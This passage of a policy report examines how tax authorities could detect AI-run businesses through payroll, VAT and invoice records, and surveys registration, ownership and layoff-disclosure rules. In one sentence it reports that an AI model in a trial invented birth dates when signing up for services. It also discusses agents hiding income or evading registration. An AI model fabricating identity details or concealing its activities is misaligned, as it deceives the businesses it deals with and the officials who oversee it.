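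The authority can also estimate the payroll test's false-alarm rate without visiting any firms. Agents could do almost no paid work in 2023, so hardly any firms in that year's records could have been run by AI. If the analyst runs the test on those records, nearly every flag will be a false alarm, so the share of firms flagged is a fair estimate of the rate. This works less well for the check on AI purchases, because ordinary firms bought much less AI in 2023 than they do now.

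False alarms matter less where AI-run firms are common. In an industry of 1,000 firms, 100 of them AI-run, the first test alone would flag 80 firms correctly and 18 wrongly, so 82% of the flags would be right. This is a reason to begin with industries where junior hiring has already fallen. For the same reason, a list of names will be least reliable early on, while AI-run firms are still rare and a warning would be most useful.

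### Whether the warning would be early

How early an alert comes depends first on when the records arrive. The table shows each delay, counted from the middle of the period the record covers. The figures in the last column apply if AI-run firms had 10% of an industry's sales at that midpoint and their share doubles every year.

| Record | Delay | AI-run share when it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Italian electronic invoice | Up to 12 days | 10% |
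| British monthly payroll filing | About two weeks | 10% |
| American quarterly payroll totals | 2½ months | 12% |
| British quarterly VAT return | Just under 3 months | 12% |
| EU platform report | 7 months | 15% |
| American company's income tax return | 9½ months, or 15½ with an extension | 17% to 24% |
| EU crypto report from another country | 15 months | 24% |
| British company tax return | 18 months | 28% |
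| Country-by-country report | 18 months, or 21 for foreign authorities | 28% to 34% |

The first four are recent enough for a warning, and the others can only confirm one. But the analyst's method can add as much delay as the slower filings. Suppose the translation agency dismisses all ten employees on January 1, and the alert looks for a fall of at least a third in wages. If the alert uses total wages over the last four quarters, the total will have fallen by only 25% at the end of March and by 50% at the end of June, so the alert must wait for the British VAT return that arrives in August. If it compares the first quarter with the same quarter a year earlier, it can flag the agency in May, but one unusual quarter can distort this comparison more easily. If officials need six months to check their sample by hand, an AI-run share of 10% will have grown to 14% before they finish.

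Governments have used tax filings as early economic signals. Britain's Office for National Statistics publishes a monthly count of employees from payroll filings. It first estimated that the count fell by 109,000 in May 2025, then revised the fall to 25,000 a month later. The difference was only about 0.3% of all employees, but the first estimate of the fall was more than four times the revised one. In 2019, the same office began publishing indexes based on VAT returns, which compare the number of firms with rising turnover to the number with falling turnover. It offered them as an early picture of large changes in the economy, not as a forecast of GDP. For an AI alert, waiting for a second month of payroll data seems worthwhile, since a share that doubles every year grows only from 10% to 10.6% in a month.

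The United States has a signal of new businesses before they start trading, because founders apply to the IRS for an employer identification number and the Census Bureau counts the applications. FedScoop reports that the count comes out two weeks after the data, whereas the previous measure of new businesses took two years. In *Early-Stage Business Formation*, Bayard, Dinlersoz and colleagues found that the applications give timely information about where and when businesses will form.

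*Business Applications as a Leading Economic Indicator?* (Asturias, Dinlersoz and colleagues, 2024) separates business applications that are likely to lead to a business with employees from the rest. Growth in applications from these likely employers comes before growth in total nonfarm employment. In the *Online Appendix for "Are Business Applications Early Economic Indicators?"*, which accompanies a 2023 version of the work, the lead is nine months, even when the data include the pandemic. Other parts of the relationship do not hold when the pandemic is included, and some of the correlations change sign.

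According to the U.S. Census Bureau, business applications fell slowly and persistently in the recession after Lehman Brothers collapsed, but during the pandemic in 2020 they dipped and then surged, with a shift toward businesses unlikely to employ anyone. AI-run start-ups would cause the same shift, so an analyst should watch the applications that are unlikely to lead to jobs, which employment forecasters have less reason to follow. A rise in them would be an early hint at best, since many applicants never trade and the pandemic shows that a rise can have other causes.

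Economists could establish that nine-month lead because official employment figures eventually arrived for comparison. No official figure exists for AI-run firms' share of sales, so nobody can yet test an AI alert this way. A partial substitute is to run the alert on an old change with a known date, such as a large company's decision to move its call centers abroad, and see how soon it would have detected the change. That would test how quickly the payroll signals respond, but not whether they can identify AI.

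### Finding confirmed cases

To measure errors or train a model, the authority needs some firms it knows are AI-run and some it knows are not. It could find them in several ways, each with a different bias.

| Source of cases | Advantage | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses that announce they are AI-run, such as Andon Labs' shops | Cheap, and easy to confirm | Experiments and publicity are not typical of the market |
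| Audits that officials are doing anyway, with a question added about who makes the decisions | Officials already have the firm's books | Auditors mostly choose firms they suspect of underpaying tax |
| A random sample of firms | Represents all firms | Finds very few AI-run firms while they are rare |
| Invented records, such as the translation agency's, inserted into a copy of the data | Tests whether the software works | The analyst finds only what she thought of |

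In a country where one firm in a thousand is AI-run, officials would have to examine 1,000 random firms to find one. They would find more by taking half of the sample from the flagged firms. If they examine 500 of the 20,780 flagged firms, they should find about 19 AI-run ones. If they examine 500 unflagged firms, they will most likely find none, and that result is compatible with almost 6,000 missed firms across the country. The sample would therefore give a reasonable estimate of how many flags are wrong, but a very poor estimate of how many AI-run firms the test misses. Sampling within one heavily exposed industry would give a better estimate for the same work.

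A model needs examples of both AI-run firms and firms that are not AI-run. Treating every unexamined firm as not AI-run would mislabel some of them, and the model would learn to ignore the AI-run firms that the authority has missed so far. Researchers on ghost firms have had the same problem. VoxEU cites a 2018 paper by Mittal, Reich and Mahajan on finding fraudulent firms with "one-sided labels", meaning that some firms in the data are known to be fraudulent but none are known to be honest. An authority that had examined a random sample would have at least some firms that it knew were not AI-run.

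The analyst should also test the model on cases from a later period than the ones used to train it. A model trained on the AI-run firms of 2026 might learn that they spend 20 euros on AI for every 100 euros of sales, and then miss the same firms in 2027 because AI prices had halved. Testing it on more firms from 2026 would not reveal the problem.

### Estimating an industry's share without naming firms

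A warning system does not have to know which firms are AI-run. It only has to know roughly how much of an industry they account for, and that is an easier problem because errors in both directions can cancel out or be corrected. If the analyst knows the test's error rates, she can work backward from the number of flags:

AI-run share = (share of firms flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

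In an industry where 10% of firms are AI-run, the first test correctly flags 8% of all firms and wrongly flags 1.8%, for a total of 9.8%. The formula gives (9.8 − 2) ÷ (80 − 2), which is 10%. The analyst could calculate this share without knowing which flags were right.

She will not know the error rates exactly, but in such an industry a small mistake in them barely changes her estimate. If she believed the false-alarm rate was 1.9% when it was 2%, she would estimate the share at 10.1%. For the whole country, where the true share is 0.1%, the same mistake would more than double her estimate, from 1,000 AI-run firms to about 2,280. So the method is useless for counting the first few AI-run firms but works well at about the share where an alert should sound.

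A random sample can also estimate AI-run firms' share of an industry's sales, without any model. Officials would give each firm a chance of selection in proportion to its sales, and the proportion of AI-run firms in the sample would then estimate that share. If a sample of 400 firms from a large industry gave an estimate of 10%, the margin of error would be about three percentage points either way. Sampling a dozen exposed industries every quarter would require 19,200 examinations a year, nearly as many as the number of flags from the first test. The authority could instead use the formula every quarter and draw a sample only where the estimate approached 10%.

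With an industry estimate, the authority also doesn't have to act against any particular firm on weak evidence, and no wrongly flagged owner has to prove that people work for her. Officials must still be able to tell whether agents or people make the decisions at each firm they examine in the sample, and for that they need truthful answers from someone who knows.

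## Rules that tie each AI-run business to an answerable person

An official can get those answers only if some identifiable person has a duty to give them. Most countries already require a business to name such a person when it registers. Lawmakers wrote these rules to collect tax, protect creditors and fight money laundering, not to find out who does the work.

### What registration already demands

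To get an employer identification number, its federal tax number, a business in the United States must name a "responsible party", a human being who owns or controls it. The business must report any change of responsible party within 60 days. The translation agency's owner would qualify whether she corrected every draft or only checked the bank balance twice a year, because the power to direct the agency's money is enough.

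Company law also requires corporations to have directors. American states generally require these to be human, as Fagan (2026) notes in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, but a limited liability company (LLC) doesn't need a board. Fagan describes how a person might found an LLC, sign an agreement that binds it to follow a program's output, and then withdraw, leaving a company with no members. The model law on which many states base their rules dissolves an LLC after 90 days without members, but Fagan reads it as letting the founding agreement override this. New York allows 180 days or whatever other period the agreement sets. Fagan considers it uncertain whether such a company would remain lawful after the grace period.

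A name on a form is also of little use if nobody checks it. In Andon Labs' trial, Gemini 4 Neon invented birth dates when it signed up for services. Britain requires every company to have at least one human director, and in November 2025 it began requiring directors to prove their identity.

Beneficial-ownership registers record the people who ultimately own or control a company, even through other companies. The US register now covers very little. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit. It exempted companies with more than 20 full-time employees, over $5 million in receipts and a physical office. A business without staff could not have used that exemption however much it sold, so the register would have covered many of the firms that payroll filings miss. But in March 2025 the Treasury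 exempted all companies created in the United States. This second exemption still stood in January 2026, according to the FinCEN notice that Arbel and colleagues cite, and only certain foreign companies had to report. Many states also let people form an LLC without disclosing who owns it.

The EU has kept its registers of beneficial owners, but its Court of Justice struck down general public access in 2022. Tax authorities can still use the registers, and member states had until July 2026 to open them to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists who investigate money laundering. A company that can find no beneficial owner has to name its senior managers instead. If AI agents managed the company and nobody owned it, it would have no one to name.

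### The Algorithmic Corporation

None of these rules requires a company to disclose that agents run it. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company for this purpose, the Algorithmic Corporation or "A-corp", which humans own and AI agents manage. Like an ordinary company, it can hold property, make contracts and be sued in its own name.

To set up an A-corp, the translation agency's owner would disclose her identity to a public registry and give a secret digital key to an AI manager. The manager would use the key to sign contracts and payments. It could also issue limited permissions to other agents, for example letting one quote prices and another spend up to 5,000 euros a month on AI services. The registry would hold a matching public key, so a customer's software could check within a second that the agency had authorized a quote. An act without a valid signature would not bind the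 agency. If an agent did something unlawful, investigators could trace its permission back to the manager's key, then to the A-corp and its owner. A change of owner would take effect only once the registry recorded it.

Arbel and colleagues want the A-corp to provide both thin and thick identity. Thin identity links an agent's acts to a human. Thick identity sorts AI systems into separate, lasting agents with coherent goals, which is hard because agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. Arbel and colleagues consider thick identity necessary because an owner cannot watch everything her agents do. Courts would then need to penalize the agents themselves by taking resources they need to pursue their goals. Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to develop thick identity without anyone having to define it, because a manager that shared its key with an agent with different goals would risk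 losing the company's money, and A-corps that often made this mistake would go broke.

A tax authority mainly needs thin identity, because it has to know who owes the tax and who must answer its questions. The tax bill is the same whether one agent or 200 did the translating. Thick identity would matter if an agent hid sales on its own initiative, since fining an owner who knew nothing about it might not change what the agent did.

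An A-corp with its own tax number would file its own returns, so an analyst could see its sales separately, whereas the sales of Anthropic's office shop would have been hidden in a larger company's accounts. The registry would also supply some of the confirmed cases that an authority needs to test an alert. But it would not list only AI-run businesses, because Arbel and colleagues would eventually require an A-corp for any agent that takes economically significant actions. A fully staffed agency that let one agent accept orders would need one too, so the analyst would still have to compare sales with payroll across the whole group.

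Knowing who owns an A-corp does not guarantee that its tax will be paid. Arbel and colleagues favor limited liability for A-corps, partly to encourage people to use them. Suppose the agency owes 25% tax on its profit of 700,000 euros. The owner could withdraw the whole profit as it came in and leave the A-corp with nothing to pay the 175,000 euros. Courts can hold owners personally liable if they leave a company short of capital or use it for fraud, and Arbel and colleagues want courts to do so readily, but this is a slow way to collect tax from an owner who lives abroad.

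### Why registration would have to be compulsory

Some customers would prefer to deal with an A-corp because they could sue it over a bad translation. Arbel and colleagues doubt that this preference would bring in enough agents. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never chose to deal with it. Some agents will present false credentials. Some customers, such as money launderers, want anonymity themselves, and others would rather not check an agent's credentials, because checking costs money and ignorance protects them from blame.

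The customers who don't care are probably the largest problem for tax. Most will be members of the public, who can't deduct VAT and so have little use for a proper invoice. Voluntary registration would therefore work better for an agency that translates contracts for companies than for one that translates birth certificates for families.

Arbel and colleagues propose requiring agents to present credentials and requiring the businesses and platforms that deal with them to check those credentials. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm, and regulators could shut unregistered agents out of the financial system. They also sketch a lighter version limited to areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. That version might be easier to pass, but it would leave out the translation agency and most other businesses that sell office work.

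The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki would go further and ban algorithms from running businesses, arguing that such businesses would mostly be useful for crime. LoPucki also expects them to move to whichever country regulates them least. Arbel and colleagues answer that a large country can impose its rules on anyone who wants access to its markets or computing power. That answer is less convincing for a company that can earn enough without American customers.

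A broader objection is that A-corps would speed up the loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because successful ones would accumulate much of the economy's wealth. Arbel and colleagues reply that the returns from automation will go to someone in any case, quite possibly the few companies that own the technology. A government can tax an A-corp's assets and share out the proceeds. They add that people will keep the vote and can use it to bar AI from critical sectors or limit an A-corp's size.

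This answers the worry about inequality better than the worry about power. Arbel and colleagues assume that citizens' votes will keep their power, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that citizens would lose influence over a state that no longer depended on their taxes. Still, the registry would show a government how much wealth A-corps held, which it would need to know under either view.

### Agents that nobody owns

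An A-corp needs a human owner to register it. The economist Tyler Cowen (2023), in *The taxman will eventually come for AI too*, considered agents without an owner. Because agents can create other agents, Cowen expected that some AI income would belong to no person or company. Leaving such agents untaxed, like honeybees, would be the simplest policy, but it would give them an advantage over people who pay tax on their work. It would also tempt owners to renounce their agents while still benefiting from what the agents did. Cowen also wondered what would happen if a country such as Estonia offered to let AIs work tax-free.

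Fagan gives the example of a program that prepares simple tax returns. If its owner's identity is lost or hidden, its income may go untaxed. The program can then charge less than rivals whose owners pay tax, and over time it takes their customers.

The more profitable the work, the further an ownerless business could undercut a firm that pays tax. After 25% tax, the translation agency keeps 525,000 euros of its 700,000 profit. An ownerless rival with the same costs could sell the same translations for 825,000 euros instead of 1,000,000, pay no tax, and also keep 525,000. If competition had already cut the price of this work to 350,000 euros, the agency's profit would be only 50,000, and the rival could undercut it by less than 4%. The threat to honest firms is therefore greatest in the early years, while AI-run businesses still earn unusually high profits.

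Fagan's solution is to give every agent an owner. If someone can trace the agent to its maker, the maker should own it, just as the owner of a cow owns its calf. Lawyers call this accession. Suppose one of the translation agency's agents founded a second agency without telling anyone. The second agency would belong to the owner of the first, who would owe tax on its profit. Fagan argues that this also encourages investment, because people will build better agents if they can keep what the agents produce.

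When nobody can trace an agent's maker, Fagan draws on the law on lost property and wild animals. An agent on a company's private server would belong to that company. An agent on rented cloud computers would belong to whoever first broke its encryption and took control of it, a rule known as first possession. The cloud company would have no special claim, because it did nothing to attract the agent and does not control it. If capturing an agent would cost more than the agent was worth, a government or charity could offer a bounty.

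One alternative is to let the agent own property and pay its own tax. Fagan objects that the agent could then create untraceable agents and hide its income in them, much as a human tax evader would.

### Whether a finder would report the income

Fagan expects first possession to bring in tax quickly, because a known owner can be made to pay. But taking control of an agent doesn't identify the finder to the tax authority, and Fagan proposes neither a duty to report a capture nor a reward for declaring the income that follows.

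Suppose a programmer takes control of an ownerless translation agency that makes a profit of 700,000 euros a year. If she declares the profit, she owes 175,000 euros in tax. If she hides it, she keeps it all unless she is caught, and no employee or former owner can expose her. With a fine equal to the evaded tax, as before, she would owe 350,000 euros in tax and fine if caught, so hiding the profit pays on average unless the chance of exposure is at least 50%.

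She does have one reason to come forward, since without recognized ownership she cannot easily sell the agency, borrow against it or take a rival claimant to court. Lawmakers could strengthen this incentive by granting ownership only to finders who register and file tax returns, and letting the next finder claim any agent whose holder has not. If the agency were worth three years of after-tax profit, or 1,575,000 euros, evading tax would put 1,925,000 euros at risk, up from 350,000, and would stop being worthwhile at a 9% chance of exposure. Rival finders would also have a motive to look for undeclared agents, and would partly replace the employees who might once have reported the evasion.

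A bounty could work similarly if the government paid it only after the finder had registered and declared a year's income. A reward of 20% of the first year's tax would cost the government 35,000 euros and leave it with 140,000 that it would not otherwise have received.

Fagan treats control of the code as easy to verify, but two people could each capture a copy of the same agent. Control of the agent's bank account or digital wallet would be a better test, because the income goes there. Hunters would also have to break into agents before they could be sure that nobody owned them. Doing so on a cloud company's computers is generally a crime today, and Fagan acknowledges that lawmakers would have to change this. Legalizing it would put agents with legitimate owners at risk, so a government might prefer to license only a few hunters.

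### Schemes for registering agents

Other proposals would identify the agent itself, without building a company around it. In 2025 a group led by Tobin South proposed extending website login standards so that a user could sign a token that names an agent and limits what it may do. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has proposed that governments set up a system to register and identify autonomous agents. A government register would give tax officials a list of agents to match to taxpayers, whereas login tokens would stay with users and the websites they deal with.

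Cowen returned to the subject in August 2026 in an essay with Sonia Farrell Pearson. Broughel's *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents* describes their proposal for "untethered" agents, whose actions nobody can practically trace to an accountable person or institution. An agent can become untethered by accident, for example if its creator dies. Cowen and Pearson would require agents to register and hold capital, and would make computing providers and payment companies liable for dealing with agents that do not. They compare an unregistered agent to a ship without a flag, which any port may turn away.

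They admit that an agent could avoid these companies by using private hardware, stolen credentials and cryptocurrency. Broughel points out that criminals also get around banks' identity checks, but governments keep the checks because they improve behavior at the margin. For a warning system, refusals could be as useful as registrations. If providers had to report each agent they turned away, an authority would have a rough count of attempts to trade without an owner, which tax records don't currently contain.

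Argentina has come closest to a law written for AI-run companies. In May 2026, President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a draft reform of company law. The Next Web's *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (2026) reports that the draft would let agents run a company with no human shareholders. Even the most autonomous type of company it allows would need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for the company's obligations at formation.

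The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that nobody can send an AI to prison. Milei replied in Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that a company with its own assets gives people harmed by an AI something to claim against. His point is fair for creditors, including the tax authority, as long as the company still has the assets when they make a claim.

On August 19, iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reported that the government had given ground and that AI companies would have to name a responsible person. At the end of September, ABC Color's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) still described the bill as allowing non-human corporations, and quoted experts who called it a leap into the void. A separate bill in the lower house, Cámara de Diputados'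 *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, combines automated companies with human responsibility and the identification of beneficial owners.

For a tax analyst, the most useful part of the government's draft is a naming rule. Companies that do business through AI agents without needing employees would have to put the word "Automated" in their names, according to *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a summary by the law firm Marval. A company's name appears on its invoices and tax registration, so an analyst could find these companies with a text search. A company that wanted to avoid the label might hire one part-time employee and argue that it no longer fitted the description.

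No country appears to require AI agents in general to register. The closest existing laws that Arbel and colleagues identify are in Wyoming and Tennessee, which recognize companies governed through software on a blockchain. They see the A-corp as a modest step beyond these laws, but they would avoid blockchains, which people often use to stay anonymous.

### What each rule would reveal about the translation agency

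The table shows how the main rules apply to the agency after it replaces its staff with agents. The active owner reviews the agents' decisions every evening, while the nominal owner only collects the profit.

| Rule | Active owner | Nominal owner | No owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| US responsible party | Her name | Her name | A false or outdated name, if the agency has a tax number at all |
| Human directors | A director's name | A director's name, perhaps someone who only signs | Nothing, if it is an LLC without members |
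| Beneficial-ownership register | Her name | Her name | A blank or false entry |
| A-corp | Her name, and that agents act for the agency | The same | Nothing, because it could not register |
| "Automated" in the company's name | That agents do the work | The same | The same, plus a legal representative's name |
| Accession | Nothing new | That she still owes the tax if she disowns the agency | The maker's name, if someone can trace it |
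| First possession | Nothing new | Nothing new | The finder's name, if the finder comes forward |
| Refusal by computing and payment companies | That the agent is registered | The same | That a company turned it away, if it has to report this |

The rules are most useful for telling a business that has an owner from one that doesn't. They hardly help to distinguish an active owner from a nominal one, but they give an official someone to question. An active owner could probably explain why their agency cut its prices in March, while a nominal owner would have to ask the agent. The authority can also count how often each name appears. Someone responsible for 200 agencies is unlikely to be reviewing all their decisions every evening, although this count would miss a nominal owner with a single agency.

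Personal liability would give a nominal owner a stronger reason to pay attention. If a US company withholds tax from its employees' wages and deliberately fails to hand it over, the IRS can already collect the money from the individuals responsible. But a company without employees withholds nothing from wages, so replacing its staff with agents also frees its managers from this risk. Lawmakers could close the gap by making a named person liable for the income tax of any company that reports large sales and no payroll, so that person would need to know what the company's agents were declaring.

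## Rules for reporting what AI agents sell, buy and replace

A government may know who is responsible for an AI-run business but not what its agents sell, what the business pays for them or which workers they replaced. Lawmakers could require someone to report each of these facts. An analyst could trust a report more if the person or firm making it knows the fact, someone would lose by a false report, and the analyst can check it against another record. Wage reporting does well on all three counts because the employer knows what it pays, a false figure costs either the worker or the firm money, and the analyst can compare the report with the worker's own tax return.

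The table applies these questions to four possible rules. Nobody appears to have proposed the invoice field or the spending line, so they are illustrations. Ecuador has a partial precedent for provider reports, and some American states already require employers to disclose layoffs caused by AI.

| Rule | Who knows the fact | Who would lose by a false report | Which record can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
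| A field on each invoice for sales that an agent concluded | The seller | Almost nobody | The seller's own logs |
| Yearly reports by AI and cloud providers of their sales to each business customer | The provider | The customer, whose own return would no longer match | The customer's VAT and company tax returns, and the provider's accounts |
| A line for AI spending on company tax returns | The company, unless its AI comes bundled with other products | Almost nobody | Provider reports and invoices |
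| Employer disclosure of jobs cut because of AI | The employer, though it may have had several reasons | Almost nobody | Payroll filings, for the number of jobs but not the cause |

### Asking the firm about its agents

An invoice field would be the most direct of the four rules, and electronic invoicing would deliver the data within days. An analyst could add up the marked sales in an industry without estimating anything. But sellers would have trouble deciding which sales to mark. Suppose an agent quotes 500 euros for a translation, the customer accepts, and the agency's owner glances at the order that evening. Owners would disagree about whether this was the agent's sale or their own.

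Nobody outside the tax agency would have a reason to correct a seller who didn't mark an invoice as an agent's sale. A business customer checks the price and the VAT because its deduction depends on them, but it can deduct the same VAT whether a person or an agent made the sale. If marked invoices led to more audits, many sellers would leave the mark off. A registry that let agents sign their quotes would help, because an auditor could compare the signature with the invoice.

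A line for AI spending on the company tax return has a similar weakness. The translation agency can deduct its 200,000 euros whether it calls them AI, software or administration, so it has no tax reason to lie or to be careful. If the government taxed AI spending, firms would have a reason to call it software. The information would also arrive too late for a first alert. The line's main advantage is that it could cover firms that run AI on their own computers and have no AI provider to report them.

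### Jobs cut because of AI

Governments have made the most progress on rules for reporting layoffs. In the United States, federal and state laws known as WARN Acts generally require large employers to warn workers and officials before a mass layoff. New York was the first state to add a question about automation to its notice form. National Law Review reports that Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the change in January 2025 and that the question appeared on the form that March. An employer ticks a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and then names the technology.

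Employers generally have to file 90 days before layoffs, so a truthful answer about whether the layoffs are related to AI would come early. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), in *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs*, explain that employers must answer and that the rules cover, among other cases, layoffs of 25 or more full-time employees who make up at least a third of a site's staff.

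In a little over a year, more than 160 companies filed notices, and none attributed layoffs to AI or automation. If one in twenty had ticked the box for AI or automation, there would have been eight such notices. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still reported none on December 3.

Employers' public statements give a very different impression. Giella cites a count by the firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas, in which employers blamed AI for 142,393 American job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts. The two figures cover different places and periods, but the contrast is large enough to matter. The public count may be too high, because blaming AI can make a firm look efficient to investors. A legal notice goes to the state and the workers losing their jobs, and ticking the box brings the employer no benefit. The employment lawyer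 Michael Goldfarb told Giella that the form also lacks clear guidance on what counts.

Other laws and bills ask for more detail.

| Rule | Employers covered | What they would disclose | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 951 | Sites with 75 or more employees, for layoffs of 50 or more and for closures and relocations | Number and type of jobs lost to automation, the tasks automated and the kind of technology | Signed September 30, 2026 |
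| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Employers that file layoff notices | Whether the layoffs are connected to AI or other technology | In force since October 2026 |
| New York AI Labor Information Act | Businesses with more than 50 employees, and publicly traded ones | Yearly estimates of jobs lost, gained and left unfilled because of AI, and any human oversight of the AI | Passed in June 2026; unsigned in early September |
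| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Major companies and federal agencies | Layoffs, hires and unfilled jobs due to AI, every quarter | Still a bill in early December 2026 |

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, sponsored the federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025), which went to the Senate's labor committee on November 5, 2025. The Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025) says the Department of Labor would compile the reports and publish the results. Some privately held companies could also have to report, according to Fox News. Three House members introduced a version in June 2026. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reported that a bipartisan pair of senators was still pressing for better data in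 July. It also cited experts who expected AI to change people's tasks more than cause mass unemployment. Counting layoffs would miss changes in tasks.

California's law is weaker than its sponsors once wanted. GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026) still describes an earlier version, which covered layoffs of as few as 25 workers and required employers to give notice when they stopped hiring for a job because of AI. Instead of requiring that notice, the enacted text orders the state's employment department to study such hiring stops by January 2028. The change makes the law much less useful as a warning system, because the American payroll data suggest that firms have reduced junior employment mainly by hiring less. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the law left the coverage thresholds, the 60-day notice period and the penalties unchanged. Giella reports that the law takes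 effect in July 2027, although the enacted text sets no such date.

The California Employers Association (2026) reports that the department has launched a dashboard of AI's effects on employment by sector, based on unemployment insurance data. Officials could compare the notices with this dashboard, and would have reason to question them if jobs fell quickly in an AI-exposed sector whose employers reported no AI layoffs.

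New York's pending bill comes closest to what a warning system needs. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would require each covered business to report by March 1 on the previous year, including jobs it decided not to refill. The business would also have to describe any human oversight of its AI, which could help an official tell supervised businesses from unsupervised ones. A business that failed to report could owe up to $500 a day, but the state would reduce or waive the penalty if the business complied within 90 days. In July, the bill was awaiting Governor Hochul's signature, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). Legislators were still urging her to act in September, according to *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026). The Business Council of New York State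 opposes the bill in *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)*, calling the annual report "intensive".

None of these rules would cover the translation agency, which had only ten employees. A larger firm could avoid filing New York's annual report by replacing most of its employees. If a private company with 200 translators replaced 160 of them, it would have 40 employees left and might be exempt before its report was due. A threshold based on sales would prevent this.

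### What firms in Ecuador did when reports covered only one side

A report that someone can check may still change little if it covers only half of a firm's accounts. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied a campaign that Ecuador's tax authority ran before its search for ghost firms. In 2011 and 2012 the authority emailed companies almost 8,000 notices about tax returns that declared less revenue than other parties' records showed. It had added up the purchases that each company's customers reported making from it, and supplemented this with data on card sales, exports and bank interest. The returns were for 2008 to 2010, so a company could only change what it had declared, since its business in those years was already done.

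Between 11% and 19% of the companies in each round filed a corrected return. The authority could prosecute the others only if its staff had delivered a written notice in person, which it could not afford to do. Companies that raised their declared revenue added 93 cents for each missing dollar when the notice gave the missing amount, but 36 cents when it mentioned only that some revenue was missing.

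They also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every dollar of revenue they added. Taxable profit therefore rose by about 3.7 cents for each dollar of missing revenue ((1 − 0.96) × 0.93). They most often listed the new costs under "Other Administrative Costs", which are hard to verify.

The authority chose companies with large gaps rather than selecting them at random. But companies that received no notice hardly ever amended their old returns, and neither did the notified companies before their notices arrived, so the notices almost certainly caused the corrections. It is less certain that the added costs were false. Officials tended to audit companies with low profit for their revenue, so some companies had probably hidden real costs along with real sales to look small and ordinary. In 26% of all company returns, declared costs were below what suppliers and customs records showed.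 Carrillo and colleagues doubt that honest mistakes explain the pattern, partly because 28% of the notified companies had originally declared no revenue.

Suppose the translation agency had declared sales of 800,000 euros instead of 1,000,000 and then responded to a notice as the Ecuadorian companies did. It would add 186,000 euros of sales and about 178,600 of costs. Its profit would rise by only 7,440 euros, so a finance ministry would gain just 1,860 euros from a 25% tax. The correction would be much more useful for a warning system that measures AI-run firms' share of sales, because it would recover 93% of the missing amount, though the agency's value added would still be far too low.

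A report on AI purchases would cover a business's costs rather than its sales, and it could reduce tax revenue at first. Suppose the agency hides half its sales and half its AI bill. It declares 500,000 euros of sales, 100,000 of AI services and 100,000 of other purchases, for a profit of 300,000. If its AI provider now reports the full 200,000, the agency can safely deduct the other 100,000. Its declared profit falls to 200,000, and the state loses 25,000 euros of tax.

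The same correction would make the agency easier to notice, because its AI spending would rise from 20 to 40 euros per 100 euros of declared sales. An analyst could then look for the missing sales in customers' invoices and in reports from platforms and payment firms. An authority that introduces provider reports should have at least one of these records of sales ready. Otherwise, the provider reports will mostly help firms claim their deductions.

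A tax authority should ask each firm for its own AI spending figure before showing it the amount the provider reported. When notices in Ecuador gave the amount, 36% of the companies that corrected their returns matched it exactly. If the authority filled in the AI spending line from the provider's report, most firms would probably accept the figure, and the line could no longer be used to check the report.

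### Reports from AI providers, and the token-tax audit

The precedent for provider reports comes from Ecuador. At the time of the study, companies there with annual sales above $200,000 had to list what they sold to each client firm, and any company that wanted to deduct VAT on its purchases had to list its suppliers. A rule for AI would require similar reports for a single kind of purchase.

Irwin and colleagues designed a more elaborate check for their proposed tax on tokens, or units of text. The check has stages, each used only if the one before it fails. An AI company often runs its models on a cloud company's computers, and the cloud company would verify the number of tokens and report the tax due.

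| Stage | How it works | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Check from outside | The cloud company compares the reported token count with its own logs, without looking inside the AI system | The same text can divide into tokens in several valid ways, and an AI's hidden reasoning may not be visible |
| Standard rate | The tax depends on the average number of tokens for that type of model | The averages need constant updating, and the AI company may secretly use a cheaper model |
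| Inspection | The AI company shows outside auditors how its system generates text | AI companies want to protect their intellectual property |

The standard rate resembles Norway's "norm taxes", which charge a company according to typical figures when its own are unreliable. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet solved the technical problems in the first two stages. For now, an authority would have to start with inspection, which Irwin and colleagues consider the hardest to write into law. They would apply the same requirements to companies that both develop AI models and own the cloud computers that run them, but then nobody independent would check the count.

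Reporting doesn't need most of the safeguards that a token tax would. A token tax depends on the exact count, so an AI company could profit by reporting fewer tokens to the government than it billed customers for. A warning system mainly needs data on what each customer paid, and the customer has its own record of that. If the provider reported 150,000 euros in payments from the agency and the agency deducted 200,000, tax officials could spot the mismatch without counting tokens.

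Reporting would also have to cover more than the tax, which would exempt the AI that businesses buy to serve their customers. An analyst would need to see that spending. The exemption could still help with reporting, because a provider would have to know which of its customers were businesses to apply it, and could use the same list for its reports.

Money is a better unit than tokens for reporting AI use, because analysts could adjust for falling AI prices more easily than for differences in how text is split into tokens. Token counts would not fall when prices did, but they depend on the language and on how each model divides up text. If a page took 500 tokens in English and 1,000 in another language, an agency could appear to double its use of AI just by switching to customers who wanted the second language.

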